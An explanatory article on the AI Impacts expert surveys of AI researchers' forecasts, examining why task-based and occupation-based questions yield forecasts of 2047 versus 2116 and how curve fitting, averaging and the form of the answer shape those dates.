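# How question wording changes AI researchers' forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, and how to report it

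## The surveys, the two questions and the gap between their answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys that ask researchers who publish at leading artificial intelligence venues to estimate when AI will reach various milestones, up to the point where machines can do everything people do. In the October 2023 round, the forecast date for that last milestone depended on the wording of the question. The organizers randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. The others were asked the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

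The organizers call the task milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the occupation milestone full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published both forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025). The preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, came out in January 2024, so citations to the study differ in date and author order.

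Most people who see these forecasts see only one of them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found evidence that writers have reported the HLMI numbers far more widely than the FAOL numbers. A reader who sees only the HLMI date, 2047, cannot know that a very similar question, put to the same kind of people in the same month, produced a date in the next century.

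### Who runs the survey and who answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For each survey, it writes individually to every author it can reach from a fixed list of publication venues. These are mainly conferences, because that is where most machine learning research appears.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers for the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* All had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The 2022 survey covered the same two conferences and drew 738 responses. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. Adding venues does not seem to have changed the results much, since respondents from the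 new venues held opinions similar to those from the original two.

With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes several steps to reduce this risk. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organizers offered about $50 and sent repeated reminders. They also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities at 84% of it. Respondents with those degrees expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a representative sample might have given a somewhat earlier date.

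None of this can explain much of the gap between 2047 and 2116. Authors decided whether to open the survey without knowing which of the two questions they would get, so that decision could not have put different kinds of people in the two groups. Few people left partway, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest figure was 90%, for a question in the FAOL part of the survey about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher.

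Each respondent saw only some of the questions. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to different topics and to different versions of the same question, partly to keep the survey short and partly to find out how much the wording matters. Survey researchers call each group an arm. According to the results summary reposted in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants answered about HLMI and others about FAOL. The 2023 HLMI forecast is based on answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL forecast on answers from 774.

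Because respondents were randomly assigned, two groups of this size should hold nearly the same views on average about the future of AI. A large difference between their answers must then come from the questions' definitions or instructions, or from whatever respondents had just been thinking about.

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

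### The two definitions

The HLMI question defined the milestone as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its instructions were to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The FAOL question first defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor then arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", which the question explains as the point when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The exception for jury members and the instruction about feasibility appear here too, in almost the same words.

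Summaries can easily omit the instruction about feasibility, which changes the meaning of both dates. Feasibility means that someone could build a machine to do the work, whether or not people adopt it. If a machine could do every part of a surgeon's job better and at lower cost, but hospitals kept their surgeons for another thirty years because of regulation, habit or patients' wishes, surgery would count as fully automatable at the start of those thirty years. So 2116 is a forecast of when all jobs could be automated, not of when the last person will lose a job. The abstract of the 2016 study can easily give the wrong impression, because it reports a 50% chance "of automating all human jobs in 120 years".

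The two question blocks differed in more than their definitions. A question block consists of a question, its definition, its instructions and the questions just before it. Before giving dates for HLMI, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL block contained no such assumption. In that block, respondents first estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last, and estimated a date for it, before reaching the question about all occupations.

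### The headline years

Respondents in both arms each gave three pairs of a probability and a date. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves in each arm into one aggregate forecast. The headline years, 2047 and 2116, are when these forecasts reach 50%. The table lists the 50% years as given in the 2025 journal article, along with the years when the 2023 forecasts reach 10%.

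| | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (all occupations) | FAOL later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, 50% chance | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 survey, 50% chance | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 survey, 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2023 survey, 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 2023 survey, people answering | 1,714 | 774 | |

FAOL comes more than sixty years later than HLMI in all three surveys. Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the repetition makes it unlikely that a gap this large is an accident of one sample.

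The gap between the two groups' forecasts is also much narrower for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. In 2023 the forecasts were ten years apart for a 10% chance and sixty-nine years apart for a 50% chance. The 2016 survey had the same pattern, with a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and of FAOL within 20, and a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of FAOL within about 120.

In all three surveys, the gap between the two questions is larger than the 44-year regional difference that was the largest difference between groups of people emphasized in the 2016 study. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. The gap is also larger than the change that drew most attention in the 2023 results, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

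These figures differ slightly from those in some older documents. The 2016 study gives FAOL as 122 years away in its text and 120 in its abstract, which would put the date at 2138 or 2136. The 2025 journal article uses 2136. The 2022 HLMI date first appeared as 2059, in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and became 2060 in the journal article. A difference of a year or two doesn't matter next to a gap of seventy, but a document that mixes the versions will look careless, so it is sensible to follow the journal article.

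A less obvious problem is that the change between surveys depends on whether forecasts are counted in calendar years or waiting times. In the 2022 announcement, AI Impacts described the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. The journal article describes the same change as only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The surveys were six years apart, so the wait for a forecast of the same date would have fallen by six years even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparisons between surveys should use either calendar years or waiting times throughout and state which.

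The table has no row for 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results of that survey as "coming soon". It has since announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so readers cannot tell from the subtitle alone how far either date has moved or whether the gap between them has narrowed. A writer who cites the series now should look for those two figures in the 2024 results before presenting 2047 and 2116 as the latest. AI Impacts also calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but its own count for 2023 was 2,778 respondents, so that claim is better left out of a citation.

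### Why the order of the dates is surprising

The definitions suggest that the task question sets a higher bar than the occupation question, so the later date for the occupation question needs an explanation.

Once HLMI arrives, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. If surgery, for example, is a single complicated task, machines can therefore do it. If it is a bundle of smaller tasks, such as reading scans, making incisions and deciding when to stop, machines can do each of those, as well as the task of putting them in the right order and adjusting when things go wrong. Surgery is fully automatable either way, and so is every other occupation by the same reasoning. FAOL must therefore arrive at the same time as HLMI or earlier.

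In symbols, let *H* be the year of HLMI and *F* the year of FAOL. The argument gives *F* ≤ *H*. Every possible future in which HLMI has arrived by some year *t* is then also a future in which FAOL has arrived by *t*, so that

P(FAOL by year *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by year *t*), for every *t*.

FAOL does not imply HLMI. "Every task" includes things that nobody does for a living, and machines might master all paid work but still fall short at some of these. Forecasts that put FAOL some years *before* HLMI would therefore have been easy to understand.

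The survey answers break the inequality by a wide margin. In 2047 the aggregate forecast for HLMI stands at 50%, so the forecast for FAOL in that year ought to be at least 50%. Adamczewski, recomputing the FAOL curve by the original method, found that it does not reach even 20% until 2051. (The recomputed curve reaches 50% in 2110, a little before the published 2116.)

The reversal appears in respondents' raw answers, before any curves are fitted or averaged. Half the sample gave a probability for each of several dates. Their median answer was 50% for HLMI within 40 years but 10% for FAOL within 50 years, although the extra decade could only have made the event more likely. The other half gave the number of years until the event reached each of several probabilities. Their median answers for a 50% chance were 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

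Nobody answered both questions, so the inconsistency is between two groups and doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. But if every researcher in the pool held views that obeyed the inequality, and reported them faithfully whichever question they were asked, the two groups' averages and medians would obey it too, apart from chance differences in who was assigned to each group. They don't, so many respondents must either have rejected a step of the argument, perhaps without noticing, or have given an answer that depended on how the question was asked.

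The step from tasks to occupations is the most open to doubt. One could object that a job involves responsibility, trust or standing that no list of tasks captures. The instruction to ignore aspects in which being human is an advantage in itself removes part of that objection, though respondents may not have applied it strictly. Grace and colleagues write that occupations might be complex tasks, be composed of tasks, or be closely connected with one of these, so HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close. Even the weaker claim, that FAOL is close, is hard to reconcile with a gap of 69 years.

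The argument also has a logical limit, because the inequality holds between forecasts made on the same assumptions, and only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL date could therefore be somewhat later without any inconsistency. Judging how much later requires the evidence on causes.

### Framing effects

Psychologists call it a framing effect when people answer differently because the same thing is described in different words. The standard example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people,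 72% preferred to save 200 for certain. A separate group of 155 people chose between the same two programs, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% preferred the gamble. Saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 out of 600 are the same outcome, so the reversal can only have come from the description.

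Grace and colleagues cite this work as their reason for giving randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of their questions. Rewording does not always make much difference. In the same 2023 survey, three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control produced medians of 5% or 10%. The difficulty of forecasting therefore does not by itself explain why the dates for HLMI and FAOL are so sensitive to wording.

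The gap may not be purely a framing effect, because the comparison with the disease problem is imperfect. Arithmetic guarantees that the two descriptions in the disease problem match, but the match between HLMI and FAOL depends on an argument about what occupations consist of. The people who designed the survey have never claimed that the questions are identical. In the 2016 study, Grace and colleagues called FAOL a "logically similar question" that put more emphasis on employment. In 2022, AI Impacts called it "conceptually similar" and admitted in the same sentence that leaving the FAOL answers out of its headline forecast biased that forecast. The 2025 article says the difference would seem to be a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event. It adds that respondents may see the two as less closely connected, or that other differences between the question blocks may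 have mattered, and that its authors do not know what accounts for the gap.

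## Working out how the forecast year was calculated

The organizers of the 2023 survey calculated the forecast years, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, from respondents' answers. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. No respondent was asked about either year. Each step of the calculation affects the result, and the FAOL date depends on these steps far more than the HLMI date does.

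### What respondents typed in

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows the answer boxes, and the 2023 survey reused it almost unchanged. About half of the respondents saw fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The others saw fixed-years questions, which named three waiting times and asked for a percentage at each. The first two waiting times were always 10 and 20 years. The third was 40 years in the HLMI question but 50 in the FAOL question. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it for consistency. Counted from 2023, the waiting times ended in 2033, 2043 and either 2063 or 2073. A respondent answering a fixed-probabilities question could have typed "24 years", which is 2047, but no question mentioned that year.

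Before calculating the forecasts, Grace and colleagues removed unusable answers, such as probabilities that fell as time went on. Across all the milestones in the 2023 survey, they dropped fewer than 8% of 17,793 sets of answers. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" in a box meant for a number of years. Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with 100 million years in 2023, and with the largest number that any other respondent had given in 2022.

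Answers like these make it useless to average the years themselves. Among the 875 people who gave waiting times for HLMI in 2023, the median answer for a 90% chance was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. Four people writing "never" would be enough to produce that mean, even if the other 871 gave ordinary numbers. The problem was milder in an earlier expert survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), which used a less demanding definition of HLMI. Respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". For a 50% chance, the median year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The mean was later because an answer can be thousands of years later than the rest but cannot be earlier than the present.

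### From three answers to a curve

The organizers of ESPAI average probabilities instead, which requires a probability from every respondent for every year. They get these by fitting a gamma distribution, which is often used to model waiting times, to each person's answers. The cumulative curve starts at 0% today, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve. The shape parameter *k* controls whether the probability starts building immediately or after a delay, and the scale parameter *θ* stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period.

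Suppose a respondent gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the waiting times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, and let G(*t*) be the height of the curve after *t* years. The fitting program looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − G(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − G(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − G(*t*₃))²

A respondent who gave the median answers in 2023 would expect a 10% chance of HLMI in 5 years, a 50% chance in 20 and a 90% chance in 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those times, so it matches the respondent's answers closely.

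Now suppose the last answer is 500 years instead of 50, because this person thinks HLMI will probably come soon but might turn out to be extremely hard. A curve with two parameters can match any two of these points but not all three. The best fit still goes through the first two and reaches practically 100% long before year 500, so it leaves out the respondent's 10% chance that HLMI takes more than 500 years.

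Adamczewski found the same problem in real answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The cause is the sum of squares, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere on the curve. But moving someone from 94% to 99% cuts their chance that the event has *not* happened from 6% to 1%, which is a much bigger change of opinion than moving them from 50% to 55%. In the worst fits to fixed-probabilities answers, the curve always missed the 10% or the 90% point and never the 50% point, so these errors are less of a concern for anyone who needs only the 50% year.

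The organizers needed the curves to combine answers from people who gave years with answers from people who gave percentages. The curves also made it easier to compare surveys, since "in 20 years" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2043 in the third.

### From many curves to one year

AI Impacts gives every respondent's curve equal weight in the aggregate forecast. With *n* respondents, the height of the forecast after *t* years is

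A(*t*) = (G₁(*t*) + G₂(*t*) + … + Gₙ(*t*)) / *n*

and the headline year is the one in which A(*t*) reaches 50%. In 2023 that took 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL, hence 2047 and 2116. Writers often call these "median" years, because 50% is the midpoint of a probability distribution. They are not the median of what respondents answered, and the curve they come from is a mean.

Three imaginary respondents show the difference. Ana expects the milestone fairly soon but isn't sure, Ben expects it later, and Chloe thinks it is centuries away. The table gives the height of each person's curve, then the mean and median of the three.

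| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 40 | 70% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 60 | 80% | 70% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 100 | 90% | 85% | 5% | 60% | 85% |

The median curve reaches 50% after 40 years and the mean curve after 60, though both come from the same opinions. The median follows Ben, who is in the middle throughout, while the mean also depends on how sure the others are. If Ana became certain that the milestone would arrive within 40 years, the mean at that point would rise to 50%, so the mean forecast would move from 60 years to 40 while the median forecast stayed the same.

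Chloe lowers the mean probability, but only by a limited amount. She contributes 0% for the next sixty years, whether she has in mind the year 2500 or the year 100,002,023. This is why Grace and colleagues could report that their results were insensitive to the number they put in place of "never". Averaging years would have made the result depend heavily on that number. If Chloe's 50% point were 400 years away, the mean of the three people's 50% points (20, 40 and 400 years) would be 153 years. If she had written "never", the mean would be more than 33 million years.

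The mean curve is also flatter than the median curve. It is higher at 10 years, when only Ana gives the milestone much of a chance, and lower from 40 years onwards, when Chloe's lower probabilities reduce it. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations.

### The raw answers

Adamczewski also published the answers as respondents gave them in 2023. The ranges in this table run from the 15th to the 85th percentile, so they leave out the lowest and highest 15% of answers.

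| | HLMI: median | HLMI: range | FAOL: median | FAOL: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 2 to 20 | 40 | 10 to 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 | 100 | 35 to 500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% | not asked | |
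| Chance within 50 years | not asked | | 10% | 0% to 60% |

The gap between the two questions appears throughout the table, so curve fitting did not create it. The median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. The median wait for a 10% chance of FAOL was 40 years, twice the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI.

The procedure does change the size of the gap, though. For a 50% chance, it widens the gap from 50 years between the raw medians to 69 years between the aggregate forecasts. For a 10% chance, it narrows the gap from 35 years to 10.

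The average differs most from the typical answer at the 10% date for FAOL. The aggregate forecast reaches 10% in 2037, after 14 years, but the median respondent who gave waiting times said 40 years. A minority of respondents made the average earlier. At least 15% put the chance of FAOL within 20 years at 30% or more, which raised the mean to 12.3%, compared with a median of 2%. The 2016 results show the same pattern. The median answers that Grace and colleagues reported for FAOL that year were 50, 100 and 200 years for the three probabilities, while their aggregate forecast reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122. So a sentence such as "researchers see a 10% chance that all jobs could be automated by 2037" describes the average of widely different opinions, and most respondents would have given a later date.

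### How far the FAOL date is an extrapolation

The HLMI date falls within the period that respondents considered. In the fixed-years group, the mean chance of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. One could draw a straight line between these two points and read off 50% at about 35 years, without any gamma distributions. (That is later than 24 years because the fixed-years group gave later dates than the other half of the sample.)

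FAOL has no such line. The last date in the fixed-years questions was 50 years away, in 2073, and the mean chance by then was only 24.7%. For the half of the sample asked these questions, the aggregate forecast between 2073 and 2116 comes entirely from the shape of gamma curves. The other half gave answers that reach further, with a median of 70 years (2093) for a 50% chance and 100 years (2123) for a 90% chance. The 2116 date is therefore partly an extrapolation and partly a summary of what people wrote.

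The extrapolation is weakest for people who answered 0% to all three questions. They must make up at least 15% of the fixed-years group, because the 15th percentile for FAOL within 50 years was 0%. Any gamma curve that stays near zero until 2073 fits their answers, whether it climbs in the 2080s or in the year 9000. Their answers don't show which curve is right, but the height of their fitted curves in 2116 still goes into the average like everyone else's.

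Fitting a gamma curve also assumes that the milestone is certain to happen eventually, because every gamma curve approaches 100%. Someone who gives FAOL a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 25% within 50 may well think it will probably never happen, but the curve fitted to those answers still rises towards 100%.

The answers do little to constrain the later parts of the aggregate forecasts. Adamczewski reran the original method and recorded when each curve reached 20%, 50% and 80%.

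| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The FAOL curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 733 to reach 80%. That puts the 80% point in the twenty-ninth century, a date few respondents can have had in mind. It is so late because some people's curves stay low for hundreds of years, and the average cannot reach 80% until enough of them have risen.

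A flat curve also makes the 50% year unstable, because a small change in probability moves it a long way. Between their 20% and 50% points, the HLMI curve rises by almost two percentage points a year and the FAOL curve by about half a point. At those rates, a five-point shift in the average probability would move the HLMI date by less than three years and the FAOL date by about ten. Above 50%, the FAOL curve is even flatter, so the same shift would move the FAOL date further.

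Minor differences in the data or the computation change the forecast year by about this much. Adamczewski's rerun gave an FAOL year six years away from the published one and the same HLMI year. When Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with authors from the newly added venues, the 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and by more than six years for FAOL.

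This matters when interpreting changes between surveys. The FAOL date moved 28 years later in 2022 and 48 years earlier in 2023, while the HLMI date never moved by more than 13 years. The early FAOL samples were also small, with 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

However, it would be wrong to dismiss the latest drop as an artifact, because it also appears in the raw waiting times for a 50% chance. Using a method that trims extreme answers, Grace and colleagues found that the average wait for FAOL had fallen by about 38 years since 2022. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (*p* = 0.005), but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 62 years, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size. For HLMI, the same test gave a fall of about 12 years, with an interval from 8 to 17.

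### Which choices in the method matter

Adamczewski repeated the 2023 analysis with different methods to see which choices affect the results. The aggregate forecasts hardly changed when he replaced the gamma distribution with other standard families of curves, or with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a person's points. They also hardly changed when he replaced the sum of squares with a measure of error that gives more weight to mistakes near 0% and 100%. Most of the original fits were acceptable, which may be why the bad ones had so little effect on the average. These tests are reassuring about the choice of curve between the dates that respondents considered, but less so about the years after 2073, because every alternative also has to extrapolate beyond the last answer.

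Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean made a large difference to the shape of the forecasts. The median curves start lower and finish higher, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, so they pack the probability into a shorter period. The 20% and 80% years depend heavily on this choice. The 50% years do not, as it happens. With medians and flexible curves, Adamczewski got 50% years for HLMI and FAOL very similar to the published ones. The gap of about seventy years is therefore not a product of using the mean. (Adamczewski's own headline year, 2073, comes from pooling the two questions, which is a separate decision.)

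Neither way of combining the curves is clearly right. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) showed that the median is convenient because, under certain conditions, taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. It also showed that median forecasts are better calibrated than mean forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen closer to 70% of the time. But that result assumes that the experts are well calibrated themselves and judge independently. Nobody knows whether AI researchers are well calibrated about events decades away, and their judgments are hardly independent, since they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Adamczewski chose the median for its convenience and expressed very low confidence that it was an improvement.

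The mean also has a weakness, because it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If one person answers 10% and another answers 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person answers 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%, but this method fails on the survey data because a single answer of 0% can reduce the whole result to zero.

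Adamczewski got around this by experimentally capping the extreme values. The ordinary mean matched the geometric mean of odds only when the caps were tight enough to count answers below about 10% as 10% and answers above about 90% as 90%. For FAOL, where the median answers to the fixed-years questions were 0%, 2% and 10%, differences among the sceptics therefore have little effect on the mean. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people who answer 0% really mean 0%.

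### The confidence band and the range of opinion

The published charts show each aggregate forecast with a narrow band around it, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the *average* curve. It does not show how far experts differ, though a reader could easily take it to mean that 95% of experts lie inside it.

The organizers calculate the band by bootstrapping. A computer draws a random sample of the same size from the respondents, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average curve. In the 2016 study, Grace and colleagues did this 10,000 times and plotted the range that contained 95% of the results for each year.

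A band of this kind shrinks as the sample grows, however much people disagree. The HLMI sample grew from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, which by itself would roughly halve the band's width. Grace and colleagues warn in a note to their chart that the band is thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged.

The range of opinion is very wide by comparison. On the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski's charts shade only the middle half of individual curves, because the interval containing 95% of them covered almost the entire chart.

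Respondents' forecasts for FAOL do not cluster around a central view. Adamczewski took the probability that each person's fitted curve gave for particular years and counted how many people fell at each level. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave FAOL a very low probability and a minority gave it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, there were two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, with far fewer people in between. By 2500 most curves were close to 100%, but enough were still low to keep the average well below that. The HLMI answers were also widely spread, but they never formed two separate clusters.

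Roughly half of the respondents think FAOL will very probably be feasible by 2116, so their curves are near 100% in that year, while most of the others have curves near 0%. The mean is therefore close to 50%, although hardly anyone thinks the chance is 50%. The median curve passes 50% at nearly the same time, because that is when the higher cluster becomes the majority. This helps explain why switching to the median left the date almost unchanged.

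The clusters are inferred, since nobody answered a question about 2080 or 2100 and the fixed-years group's curves are extrapolations at those dates. Some of the split may also come from combining the two forms of the question, because people who gave percentages tended to imply later dates than people who gave years.

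## Checking whether the form of the answer changes the forecast

The kind of answer people have to give can affect a forecast, as can the wording of the milestone. The answer may be a year, a percentage, odds of "1 in X" or a guess about what other experts will say. In ESPAI, the effect of asking for years rather than percentages can be measured directly, because AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the respondents to give years (the fixed-probabilities form) and half to give percentages (the fixed-years form).

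Comparing the two halves requires turning both sets of answers into the same kind of statement, such as "the chance of HLMI within 20 years is at least 50%." Someone who expects a 50% chance of HLMI within 15 years must agree with this statement, and so must someone in the other half who types 60% for "within 20 years." If the proportion who agree differs greatly between the two randomly chosen halves, the form of the answer has changed the forecast.

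### Years and percentages

The 2023 question about retail salespeople shows how large the effect can be. Adamczewski looked at the forecast of a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. About 85% of the people who gave years reached a 50% chance by then, whereas 50% was only the median answer for 2043 among people who gave percentages. The gap was even wider for 2073. The median percentage for that year was 90%, but at least 85% of the half who gave years reached 90% before then.

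Grace and colleagues calculated a separate HLMI forecast from each half of the 2023 sample. The 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who gave years and 34 years away (2057) for people who gave percentages. The headline year of 2047 combines the two forecasts, so it depends on AI Impacts having split the sample about evenly. The percentage form also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

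AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers in both forms, and for several milestones readers can compare them at the same date. For example, where one half's median answer for a 90% chance was 20 years, the table pairs that 90% with the other half's median percentage for "within 20 years".

| Milestone, 2016 survey | Years ahead | Chance, from people who gave years | Chance, from people who gave percentages |
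|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The effect is less regular for the 32 narrow tasks in the same survey, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts in the percentage form. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, disagreed after checking ten tasks and counting five with later forecasts, three with the same and two with earlier ones. (The published medians show an earlier forecast for one of the five, transcribing speech.) For 24 of the 32 tasks, the two forms' medians can be compared at ten years. The percentage form gave a lower chance for 15 of them, the same chance for five and a higher chance for four.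 The percentage form therefore usually produces later forecasts, but one can't assume this for any particular milestone.

The cause is uncertain. Someone asked to name a year for a 90% chance must treat the milestone as almost sure to happen eventually, whereas someone filling in percentages can enter 0 for every date. The dates in the question may also influence the answers by suggesting which periods are reasonable to consider.

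The form of the answer cannot have produced the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts assigned the form independently of the milestone. About half the people asked about each milestone gave years, and the rest gave percentages. But the form does affect how large the gap looks. In 2016 the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference that is not apparent from the waiting times.

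The form of the answer can also distort comparisons between surveys. When AI Impacts compared its 2016 HLMI result with earlier surveys, it used only the answers from people who gave years, because the earlier surveys had asked for years. A reader who compares a combined forecast with one based entirely on years could mistake part of the effect of the answer's form for a change of opinion. The HLMI forecast fell between 2022 and 2023 whichever 2023 result is used. Even the later of the two, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years in 2022's combined forecast.

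AI Impacts has also calculated timelines without asking respondents for a forecast. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI, but the question was about human-level performance in one research area, and the calculation assumes that progress won't accelerate.

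### Which form is more accurate

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but some of the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks can already be scored. In February 2023, Levermore judged which of the 32 tasks had become feasible and compared this with the median forecasts from people who gave years. The comparison could not include people who gave percentages, because the earliest date they were asked about was ten years after the survey.

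Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would win the World Series of Poker within five and a half years. Levermore judged that it had become feasible, so this forecast scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The forecast for beating the best human players at Angry Birds counted as 50%, and Levermore judged that this had not happened, so it scored 0.25.

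The score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. The forecasts implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore counted ten. Levermore then multiplied every waiting time by 1.5, which worsened the score to about 0.27. Dividing by 1.5 instead worsened it to 0.29. Multiplying moves the forecasts in the same direction as the percentage form usually does, so the worse score it produced is weak evidence that asking for years works better over short periods.

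This evidence is weak for several reasons. Levermore had to judge subjectively what had become feasible in some cases, and gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 tasks. The method rounded probabilities down to the last one a forecast had reached, so a task given a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. It also multiplied everyone's waiting times by 1.5 instead of using the answers people actually gave in the other form. Finally, success over six years may be weak evidence about forecasts for the 2040s or later.

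A direct comparison became possible in 2026, when the first date asked about in the percentage form arrived. Six tasks, including folding laundry, phone banking and winning at StarCraft, would be especially informative, because the median respondent who gave years put a 90% chance on each being achieved within ten years, while the median respondent who gave percentages put the chance at only 40% to 70%.

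Suppose the two forecasts for a task are 90% and 50%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25 if the task turns out to be feasible, and 0.81 and 0.25 if it doesn't. The 90% forecasts therefore do better overall only if more than 70% of such tasks turn out to be feasible. Anyone doing this comparison would have to judge the tasks again, because AI has advanced a long way since Levermore judged them.

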